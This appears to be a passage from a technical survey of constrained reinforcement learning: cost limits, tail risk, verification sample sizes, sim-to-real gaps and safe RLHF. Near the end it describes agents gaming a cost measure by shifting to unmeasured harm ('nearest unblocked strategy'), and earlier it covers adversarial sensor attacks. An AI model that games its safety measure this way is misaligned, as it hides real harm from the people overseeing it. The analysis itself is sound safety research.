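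Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with two numbers, x and y, where one update rule lowers the product xy by changing x and another raises it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0. At every point, the combined step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the pair spirals outwards. Their method, ReLOAD, uses "optimistic" gradients instead, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one:

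2∇_k − ∇_{k−1}.

Optimistic gradient updates adjust for how the gradient is changing, which bends the training path inwards towards a solution. ReLOAD applies them to both the policy and the multiplier, and Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the updates act directly on visit frequencies. For neural networks, the evidence for convergence is experimental.

Changing only the multiplier's update in this way is not always enough, and they prove that it fails on at least one problem. Apart from clipping, an optimistic multiplier update is the same as PID control with K_P equal to K_I and no derivative term. In the earlier example, x and y cycle endlessly when K_P equals K_I but converge when K_P is somewhat larger. Stooke and colleagues mostly used a K_P much larger than K_I, which may be why changing only the multiplier's update worked for them.

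### Pushing cost up as well as down

With all the rules so far, only the pursuit of reward raises the cost of a policy that is inside the limit. BSPG, the boundary-seeking method of Fan and colleagues, pushes it up directly. Its update has two parts:

[g_r − ((g_r · g_c)/‖g_c‖²) g_c] − κ δ g_c/(‖g_c‖ + ε),

where δ is the residual and κ sets the strength of the second part. The first part is the reward gradient without its component along the cost gradient, so a small step in that direction raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. The second part changes cost in proportion to the residual. It lowers the cost of a policy that is over the limit and raises the cost of one that is inside it.

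Suppose the reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (100, 0), κ is 0.1, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.01. The first part of the update is always (0, 4). At a cost of 20, the full update is (0.5, 4), which raises cost to 20.5. At a cost of 31, it is (−0.6, 4), which lowers cost to 30.4. Both steps close a tenth of the gap to the limit and increase reward.

Fan and colleagues want this because an ordinary multiplier gives no signal inside the limit once it has fallen to zero. It then treats a policy with a cost of 24 the same as one with a cost of 10, even if the second could earn more reward by using more of its cost budget. They prove that BSPG brings the residual to zero from either side if the gradients are exact and the cost gradient never vanishes. The proof does not cover the practical version, which estimates both the gradients and the residual.

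BSPG's update can also be written with a multiplier, which is not learned but calculated afresh each time:

λ = (g_r · g_c)/‖g_c‖² + κδ/(‖g_c‖ + ε).

When cost is below the limit, the multiplier's second term is negative. If extra cost brings little or no reward, the first term is too small to offset it, so the multiplier becomes negative and training rewards the agent for incurring cost. For example, with a reward gradient of (0, 4), raising cost brings no extra reward, but BSPG still pushes cost from 20 towards 25.

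The condition J_c ≤ d allows a robot to stay out of hazards altogether, but BSPG turns the upper bound into a target. On a floor where no hazard lies between the robot and its goals, the best policy could have a cost of 0. If BSPG did what its theorem describes there, it would train the robot to spend an average of 25 steps per episode inside hazards for no benefit. BSPG is therefore suitable only when the limit is known to restrict reward. Even then, a designer who set 25 as the most harm that is tolerable may not want the agent to aim for it.

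## Does an average at the limit keep single episodes safe?

A cost limit of 25 applies only to the average. If costs vary symmetrically around 25, about half of all episodes exceed it. Very different sets of episodes can lie behind almost the same average:

| Cost of each episode | Average | Episodes over 25 | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 20 in half, 30 in half | 25 | 50% | 30 |
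| 26 in 96%, 0 in the rest | 24.96 | 96% | 26 |
| 500 in 5%, 0 in the rest | 25 | 5% | 250 |
| 1,000 in 2.5%, 0 in the rest | 25 | 2.5% | 250 |

A robot with the costs in the third row breaks the limit in nearly every episode, but only by 1. A robot with the costs in the last row spends one in 40 episodes entirely inside hazards.

The average does limit how often severe episodes can occur. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so if a share s of episodes cost x or more, those episodes add at least s × x to the average. With an average of 25, at most half of episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most 5 per cent can cost 500 or more.

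### What the worst episodes cost

On PointGoal, the costs of single episodes in *SGPC* had a standard deviation of about 22 to 24, nearly as large as their average. Since costs cannot fall below 0, this suggests a long upper tail. An exponential distribution, for example, has a standard deviation equal to its average. If costs followed that distribution and averaged exactly the limit of 25, 37 per cent of episodes would exceed the limit and the worst tenth would average 83.

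Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst tenth directly. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. The limit was 25, and most of the PointGoal results come from three runs:

| Method | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 25.7 |
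| SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 25.4 |
| FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 25.4 |
| CPO | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 10.2 |

Only CPO met the limit on average, but its worst episodes had costs more than five times the limit. On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 246 and 455, and the average cost over all episodes was always above 50.

These averages are much higher than in the earlier benchmarks, where PPO-Lagrangian ended at 22.0 on PointGoal. One possible reason is that Tetteh and Fleming always used the policy's mean action, whereas agents choose actions partly at random in training. Of the nine results, only CPO's shows a policy that stayed within the limit on average but far exceeded it in its worst episodes, and that policy earned little reward.

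An ordinary multiplier does not correct such a tail because it responds only to the average cost. If one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode and another has episode costs of either 0 or 500 that average 25, both have the same residual and receive the same penalty.

Safety can vary between episodes even when the simulator's physics has no randomness. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained agents to balance a double pendulum in such a simulator. Agents trained with CPO or a multiplier method learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average because the safer episodes offset the less safe ones.

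*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy used in training meets its limit. This guarantee is easy to misread because the limit applies to expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. The probability refers to chance in the learning process, not the share of episodes that are safe.

### Stricter requirements

A designer who cares about single episodes can limit something other than the average. Let C be the cost of one episode. Its value at risk at level ε is the smallest cost that at most a share ε of episodes exceed. Keeping this value at or below d is the same as requiring

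P(C > d) ≤ ε.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes:

CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − ε to 1,

where q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed.

Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst episodes are. Suppose 4 per cent of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. This policy satisfies a 5 per cent cap on the probability of exceeding 25, although its average cost is 40. A cap on probability can therefore be looser than a limit on the average, and a designer may need both. The CVaR at 5 per cent is 800, far above the limit of 25. CVaR is never lower than the average or the value at risk, so a policy whose CVaR is within the limit also satisfies the limit on the average and the cap on probability.

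Comparing policies by their average cost can also favour the wrong one. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two routes, in which the one with the lower average cost is more likely to produce a catastrophic total cost.

Each condition resembles a different kind of real requirement:

| What the designer limits | Condition | Similar real requirement |
|---|---|---|
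| Average cost | E[C] ≤ d | Total energy use over many trips |
| Probability of a costly episode | P(C > d) ≤ ε | How often a robot may break a part |
| Average of the worst episodes | CVaR_ε ≤ d | Financial reserves that must cover bad years |
| Cost at every step | c_t ≤ w at every t | Distance from pedestrians |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, recommend limits on a whole episode for energy and other resources, and limits at every step for avoiding accidents. Sootla and colleagues argue that even a 99 per cent success rate may not be enough for landing an aircraft, and they would require every episode to stay within the limit.

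### A bound from the average and the spread

The method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, called Canary, caps the probability of a costly episode using only the average cost μ and the standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. For any t above 0,

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Setting t = d − μ gives an upper bound on the probability that an episode reaches the limit. If this bound is at most ε, the real probability is too. Rearranging gives the condition

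μ ≤ d − σ√(1/ε − 1).

With ε = 5 per cent, the square root is about 4.36. If σ is 4, the average cost must be at most 25 − 17.4, or about 7.6. If costs followed a normal distribution, a gap of 1.645 standard deviations would be enough, and the average could be as high as 18.4.

Cantelli's condition is so much stricter because it has to hold even for the worst possible distribution. If 95 per cent of episodes have a cost of about 6.6 and the other 5 per cent have a cost of 25, the average is 7.6 and the standard deviation is 4. With the same spread, a slightly higher average could push that 5 per cent over the limit.

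A policy with an average cost of exactly 25 satisfies the condition only if every episode costs 25. Because the average cost cannot be negative, any policy that satisfies the condition has a standard deviation of at most 25/4.36, or 5.7. The standard deviation for the PointGoal agents in *SGPC* is about four times as large.

Canary builds on CPO, whose updates need a cost that adds up step by step. The variance is E[C²] − μ², and C² can be written as such a sum. Without discounting,

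C² = Σ (c_t² + 2y_t c_t),

where y_t is the cost so far in the episode. If two steps each cost 1, they contribute 1 and 3, which add up to 2² = 4. Canary therefore gives the agent its cost so far as an extra input and treats each term of the sum as another cost.

Canary can use every episode with a cost above 0, so when most episodes incur some cost, its estimates are more stable than those from CVaR or from the simpler method of counting the episodes that exceed the limit. If 2 per cent of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains only about two violations to count. A CVaR estimate at 2 per cent also relies on about two episodes.

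### How much reward the bound gives up

The experiments used three simulated environments with 30 seeds each, and allowed 2 per cent of episodes to exceed the limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forwards, the cost is the energy it uses, and the limit is 150. PointGoal has a limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile, and the limit is 5.5. The table shows the share of episodes over the limit, then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training.

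| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| CPO that counts violations | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| Learned multiplier on CVaR | 4.8%; 48 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 1.0 |
| PPO with no limit | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.0 |

Canary kept violations within 2 per cent in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and in 26 of 30 on each of the other tasks. CPO with a CVaR limit did equally well on PointGoal, but succeeded in only 16 runs on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt.

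Canary earned 60 per cent less reward on EcoAnt than the version of CPO that counts violations, 67 per cent less on PointGoal and 30 per cent less on IcyLake. Part of that loss comes from the 2 per cent cap itself, which that version of CPO did not meet. On PointGoal, Canary and CPO with a CVaR limit met the cap equally often, so comparing their rewards is fairer. Canary earned 4.0 and CPO with a CVaR limit earned 6.4, but with standard errors of 0.6 and 2.0, the difference could be chance.

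On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended outside the constraint it was trained on, as many agents with an ordinary limit do. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 2 per cent, the constraint requires the average to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. The median gap was only 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, for which Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of no more than 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The actual rates were lower because the real distributions were much milder than the worst case, so the bound was cautious enough to make up for the missed constraint.

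Assuming a normal distribution would instead have greatly underestimated the violation rates. It predicts rates on the order of one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, but the actual rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times as high.

### Tracking the budget within an episode

An ordinary policy receives no information about past costs. It treats a robot that has already spent 24 steps in hazards the same as one in the same position that has spent none. Sootla and colleagues add the unspent share of the budget, z, to the agent's inputs:

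z_0 = 1, and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t/d.

With a limit of 25, a robot that has spent 20 steps in hazards has a fifth of the limit left (z = 0.2), so it can learn to drive more carefully from then on. Once z falls below 0, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every remaining step. This approach changes the task rather than the training method, so it works with most standard algorithms.

With an infinite penalty, a policy could avoid an infinite expected loss only by keeping every episode within the budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy also solves the strict version of the problem. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that training finds it. Real training also has to use a finite penalty. In their tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased them again, probably because of numerical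 problems.

On a pendulum swing-up task, three algorithms with budget tracking had no violations in 100 test episodes from each of five seeds, while CPO and the multiplier methods had some. In a Safety Gym navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with tracking.

Tracking the remaining budget can also help an agent use more of it. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues removed the extra input but kept the penalty. The agent then had no information about how much budget remained, so its costs fell far below the limit and it did much worse at the task.

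The method does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce them by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also take future costs into account. They add the cost so far to a learned prediction of the cost still to come, and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on this total. With their example settings and a limit of 25, the weight is almost exactly

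1 − 3^(total − 25).

The reward's weight is 0.89 when the predicted total for the episode is 23, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. An agent whose total so far is only 15 loses a third of its reward if the prediction for the rest of the episode is 9. The prediction is an average, so an unlucky episode can still exceed the limit. The scheme also relies on rewards being positive, because a negative reward multiplied by a negative weight would be positive.

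### Limits at every step

Limiting the cost of each step separately can come too late. A car that is about to hit an obstacle may have no safe action left, because it should have braked 20 steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost, Q_c, in every state the agent visits:

Q_c(s_t, a_t) ≤ δ for every t.

They set δ to 0.1 and give each unsafe step a cost of 1. A policy that met this condition would never incur a cost, since one unsafe step breaks it. The condition also rules out actions that carry too high a risk of an unsafe step later. With γ = 0.99, an action can have at most about a 12 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe step 20 steps later.

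In practice, the agent has only a learned estimate of Q_c. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to use such estimates, each with a weakness:

- Correction methods replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, which may not be the best safe action.
- Recovery methods hand control to a separate safety policy, but the two policies can conflict and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region.
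- Optimisation methods include the constraint in the training objective, but they rarely bring the cost all the way to zero.

Their own method combines correction and optimisation. A network proposes an action, and up to 20 small adjustments then lower its predicted future cost.

Guaranteeing safety at every step usually requires some knowledge of how the system responds to actions. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by accepting a small chance of failure. It limits D, the highest single-step cost in an episode, and expresses D as the sum of the increases in the running maximum. For example, costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 raise the maximum by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9.

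An earlier method limited only the expected value of D. Zhao and colleagues add a multiple k of its variance and require

E[D] + k Var[D] ≤ w.

They prove that D then stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance any policy can have. If ψ is 0.04 and k is 20, the bound is about 94 per cent. A designer is unlikely to know ψ in advance, and the guarantee is very weak if ψ is close to 0.

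### When safe episodes earn too little

A stricter constraint does not help if the agent cannot find episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on PointGoal and PointButton, in 38 training runs:

- adding the remaining budget to the agent's inputs, as in Sauté;
- pursuing reward only in states from which the agent should be able to stay safe;
- adjusting the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes;
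- predicting the worst outcomes of each action and penalising them.

On PointGoal, none of the measured policies kept the average over the worst tenth of episodes within the limit of 25. As the penalties grew stronger, reward fell towards zero, but that average stayed above about 130.

The better navigation results of Sootla and colleagues may not conflict with this, because their limits were less demanding. They set them at the average cost of an agent trained without any limit, whereas Tetteh and Fleming's limit of 25 was about half the average cost of their highest-earning PointGoal agents, even though those agents also had limits.

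On two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit without a collapse in reward. Even ordinary multiplier methods did so when trained with a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because safe episodes are common and well rewarded in locomotion, but either rare or poorly rewarded in these navigation tasks. Their experiments do not establish this as the cause.

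### Cautious answers can offset harmful ones

Developers face a similar problem when they fine-tune language models under an average limit on harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It notes that it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe, and limits the average cost instead. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

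Unlike time spent in hazards, these costs can be negative. An answer is unsafe if its cost is above 0, but a very cautious answer with a negative cost can offset it in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second answer is still unsafe.

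If costs can be negative, the average no longer limits how many answers can be harmful. One answer with a cost of −99 offsets 99 answers with a cost of 1, so 99 per cent of answers can be harmful even when the average is exactly 0.

Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as 0, however cautious it is, and cannot offset a harmful one. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

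They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The first two columns of figures come from the cost model, and the last comes from GPT-4, which judged answers to a partly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
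| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average on Alpaca-7B is far below 0, yet more than 9 per cent of its answers are unsafe. Safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones and hide them, even when the average is far from the limit.

RePO produced more safe answers on both models, but it also lowered the average cost further, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from preventing safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama3.2-3B have nearly the same average cost and nearly the same share of safe answers. The cost model's figures may also be too favourable, since RePO trained against the same kind of cost model. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, but its ratings also favoured RePO on both models.

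*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its limit. The limit still applies to the average, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. They line up the two models' answers from least to most harmful and require the new model's improvements to add up to at least a set amount. They report more harmless answers than Safe RLHF produces, with competitive helpfulness.

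A model can meet the basic version of their constraint even if its worst answers are more harmful than the reference model's, because the score counts only improvements. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −1 and half have a cost of 1, while the new model's costs are −11 and 5. The safer half improves by 10, which gives an overall score of 5, and the deterioration in the harmful half does not count. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score alone does not prove the new model is safer throughout. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the most harmful answers. If all the weight were on the worse half, the new model in this example would score 0 and fail.

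## What happens when measurements or conditions are slightly wrong?

Nobody knows a trained policy's expected cost exactly. Designers estimate it from a limited number of episodes, often in a simulator, using a cost function that may miss some of the harm. If the estimate is Ĉ and the real cost is higher by e, the policy meets its limit only if

e ≤ d − Ĉ.

If the cost limit is 25, a policy with an estimated cost of 25 breaks the limit whenever the estimate is even slightly too low. A policy with an estimated cost of 10 stays within the limit unless the estimate is too low by more than 15.

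### How many episodes does it take to check a limit?

Suppose a designer runs a finished policy for 30 episodes and measures an average cost of 24, with a standard deviation of 20 between episodes. The standard error of the average is 20/√30, or about 3.7. The true cost could plausibly be as high as 30, since a policy with that cost would average 24 or lower over 30 episodes about 5 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true cost is below a limit of 25, the measured average would have to be about 19 or lower, which is 1.645 standard errors below the limit.

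A standard deviation of 20 is realistic, or even low. In *SGPC*, which used a limit of 25, the five comparison methods had standard deviations of about 25 on CarGoal and 26 to 47 on PointButton.

The closer a policy is to its limit, the more episodes the check requires. If σ is the standard deviation and s is the true gap below the limit, the policy passes half the time when the number of episodes is about

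n = (1.645σ/s)².

For the policy to pass 95 per cent of the time, n must be four times as large. With σ = 20 and a limit of 25:

| True average cost | Episodes to pass half the time | Episodes to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11 | 43 |
| 20 | 43 | 173 |
| 24 | 1,080 | 4,330 |
| 24.5 | 4,330 | 17,300 |
| 25 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These figures assume that the measured average roughly follows a normal distribution, which isn't true when rare episodes account for most of the cost. If 5 per cent of episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing, the true average is 25, but a sample of 30 episodes has a 21 per cent chance of containing no costly ones. The designer would then measure both the average and the standard deviation as 0.

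*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a test for whether a new policy trained in simulation may replace the one running on the real system. Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the new policy's cost and approves the policy once that bound is within the limit. The test requires a known maximum cost but no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. The bound stays valid however often the designer checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as the policy passes.

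The new policy can be tested without running it on the real system. Dejavu uses episodes from the current policy and weights each cost by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to take the same actions. Suppose the current policy takes the risky option, which costs 50, in 20 per cent of episodes, and the new policy would take it in 40 per cent. Each risky episode counts double, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 2 × 50 = 20, which is the new policy's true cost. The weights also add noise. The standard deviation here is 40, compared with 24.5 for episodes run with the new policy, so the same precision takes about 2.7 times as many episodes.

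Tangri and Calliess prove that the amount of data needed grows as the gap between a policy's true cost and the limit shrinks. When noise is the main difficulty, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. The possibility of very costly episodes also sets a minimum on that number. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000 and the limit is 25, their formula gives an average of at least 1,170 episodes for a policy with a true cost of 20 and 5,840 for one with a true cost of 24, even without reweighting.

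Checking how often a policy breaks a safety rule can be just as demanding. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) estimates this probability for a simulated cart with a balancing pole and a simulated quadrotor, allowing a 1 per cent chance that the estimate is off by more than one percentage point. That precision takes about 26,500 test runs according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula. Few real robots could complete that many runs, though they are easy to do in simulation.

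### Choosing among several policies

Designers often save many versions of a policy during training and keep the one with the highest reward among those measured as safe. This selection makes the chosen policy's measured cost lower, on average, than its true cost.

Suppose a designer has ten saved policies, each with a true cost of 27, and measures each over 30 episodes as before. Each policy has a 29 per cent chance of looking safe, with a measured average below 25. If the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one policy looks safe is 97 per cent. The policies that look safe have an average measured cost of about 22.7, more than 4 below their true cost.

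Choosing by reward can make the bias worse. If extra cost brings extra reward, the most rewarding policies tend to have the highest true costs, and those that still measure as safe are likely to have measured costs that came out too low by chance. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes corrects for this. Dejavu similarly bars the designer from using the test data to train or choose the policy being tested.

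Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some policy will pass by luck. If a designer tests ten policies that are exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a strict check, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed total error probability among all future tests. In the simplest version, half goes to the first test, a sixth to the next and a twelfth to the one after that. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many tests there are.

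The experiments compared Dejavu with CPO and two other methods on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. A second simulator stood in for the real system, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu kept the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy within its target of 10 per cent. CPO, which trained directly on the second simulator without a safety test, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

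### Errors in learned cost estimates

The training program also relies on estimates. Many methods train a second network, the cost critic, to predict the future cost of an action. If the program compares these predictions with the limit, an error in the critic shifts the effective limit on the policy. For example, if the critic's predictions are too low by 3, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 has a true cost of 28.

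*SGPC* corrects for this by comparing the critic's average prediction with the average cost of recent episodes and subtracting the difference. This can remove an error that is the same in all states, but not one that varies between them. The two averages also come from different mixes of states, so *SGPC* describes the correction as a heuristic.

Errors in the critic's cost predictions can do harm even if they cancel out on average, because training favors updates with high predicted reward and acceptable predicted cost. The critic is more likely to have underestimated the cost of these updates than of others. Choosing among saved policies creates a similar bias.

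Sikchi and colleagues tested how much the quality of the estimates matters on a small task. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and takes ten steps of up to 0.2 in each direction, with random noise added. Its reward and cost at each step both equal its distance from the centre, so any extra reward adds the same amount to the cost. The limit on total cost is 2, which matters because an agent that headed straight outwards would have a total of well over 10.

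CPO, SDDPG and LBPO were each trained for 100 rounds with five seeds, using different numbers of samples to estimate the cost critic. With fewer samples, CPO and SDDPG broke the limit much more often. LBPO was less affected, probably because its barrier leaves room for moderate error in the critic.

This is direct evidence that poor estimates cause violations when nothing keeps the policy away from the limit. But the task is tiny, and because its reward and cost are identical, training pushes the policy as strongly as possible towards using the whole budget. The result doesn't show how large the effect is on tasks such as PointGoal, where estimates are harder to learn but reward and cost are less closely related.

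### Errors in what the agent observes

Even a perfectly measured policy may behave differently when its sensors are slightly off. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the best allowed policy is vulnerable because its average cost is at the limit, so any disturbance that raises the cost breaks the limit. They also pointed out that any policy that earns more reward than the best allowed one must exceed the limit. A disturbance that raises the agent's reward above that level can therefore cause violations without the drop in reward that might alert an operator.

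They tested this on agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and a PID-controlled multiplier. In the Run task, a simulated car, drone or ant earned reward for moving fast but incurred a cost for exceeding a speed threshold or crossing a side boundary. The other task was Circle. An attacking program changed each number the agent observed by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other bodies. It chose the changes to increase either cost or reward, with these average costs per episode:

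| Task | No attack | Attack that raises cost | Attack that raises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The policies were fragile, but these results don't support the explanation based on the cost limit. On four of the six tasks, the agents had almost no cost before the attack, yet their costs rose enormously. A more likely cause is physical closeness to danger. A car driving just below the speed threshold has a cost of 0, but if sensor errors make it drive slightly faster, it incurs a cost at nearly every step. The car's reward in the Run task also rose under attack, from 561 to 625, as expected if it were driving faster.

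A low average cost therefore does not protect an agent against sensor errors if the agent stays close to the point where costs begin. The attacks were close to a worst case, however. Random changes of the same size did less damage, so ordinary sensor noise should be less harmful than the attacks in the table.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also starts from the observation that small input changes can make a good policy fail, but it measures lost reward instead of cost.

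A policy with a lower average cost can be less tolerant of sensor errors. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated every action that a trained network could choose if its observations were wrong by up to a set amount. They measured the share of tested states in which all those actions kept a safe distance from obstacles. The share was 99.1 per cent for their own method, VIA, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and 97.4 per cent for RCPO, the early multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues. Yet RCPO had the lower average cost (1.17 against 1.52). The average costs varied widely, so the reversal is only suggestive.

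### From simulation to real machines

Most robots learn in simulators, which never match the real world exactly. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction. If the designer limits the average cost over all the versions, low costs in some can offset high costs in others. Suppose a car has a cost of 10 on half the simulated floors and 40 on the other half, which are slippery. Its average cost is 25, but on a slippery real floor its cost would be 40.

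As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ/(1 − γ)) × L × D.

Here D is the average error in the simulator's next-state predictions over the states the policy visits, and L is how quickly expected future cost changes between states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If L × D is 0.01, the real discounted cost can be 0.99 higher than the simulated one. That is about 40 per cent of 2.5, the discounted equivalent of a limit of 25.

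A policy at the limit in simulation is therefore not guaranteed to meet it in reality. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar bound, under which the policy exceeds the limit in reality by at most a term for the mismatch between simulation and reality. This term shrinks as the agent collects real data about the system it controls.

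As and colleagues tested policies on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings, met the constraint limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. Policies met the limit on both machines when training added an extra cost wherever the simulated versions gave different results. In a separate simulated test with the car, widening the range of throttle settings used in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the policy safe.

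These experiments show that a policy that meets a limit in simulation can exceed it in reality, but they don't show how much being close to the limit contributed. The gap between simulation and reality may be so large that even a policy well inside the limit in simulation would exceed it in reality.

Simulated violation rates can also predict real ones poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot-arm policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm, using twelve matched combinations of policy and test condition with 30 trials each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The same kinds of accident, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, occurred in both settings but at different rates. The policies were trained by supervised fine-tuning, with no cost limit. With 30 trials, a violation rate has a standard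 error of up to 9 percentage points, which may partly explain the low correlation.

VIA transferred successfully from simulation to a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, according to He and colleagues, who ran the test. Its policies stayed farther from obstacles than those of the comparison methods, and the extra distance may have left room for the simulator's errors. That would fit the argument about margins, but the test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of distance.

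### When the cost misses some of the harm

The cost function itself may be wrong, though some errors are easy to correct. If a sensor misses a fifth of the steps a robot spends in hazards, whatever the robot does, then a measured cost of 25 means about 31 actual steps in hazards. Lowering the limit to 20 would bring the actual number back to 25.

An error that depends on the agent's behaviour is more serious. Suppose a step through a marked hazard earns a reward of 2 and has a measured cost of 1. A step through an equally dangerous spot outside the sensor's range earns 1.8 and has a measured cost of 0. Without a limit, the agent prefers the marked hazard. With a multiplier of 0.5 on the cost, the marked hazard is worth only 1.5 per step, so the agent switches to the unmarked one. This lowers the measured cost without reducing the real harm.

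The agent has an incentive to favor unmeasured harm over measured harm when the limit holds back reward. Otherwise, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on measured harm, is zero at the optimum. Tightening the limit can make the problem worse because it tends to raise this penalty, while unmeasured harm remains unpenalized.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general version of this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If designers penalise one harmful way of reaching a goal, the system's next choice may be a very similar one that the penalty just misses. He expects this under three conditions:

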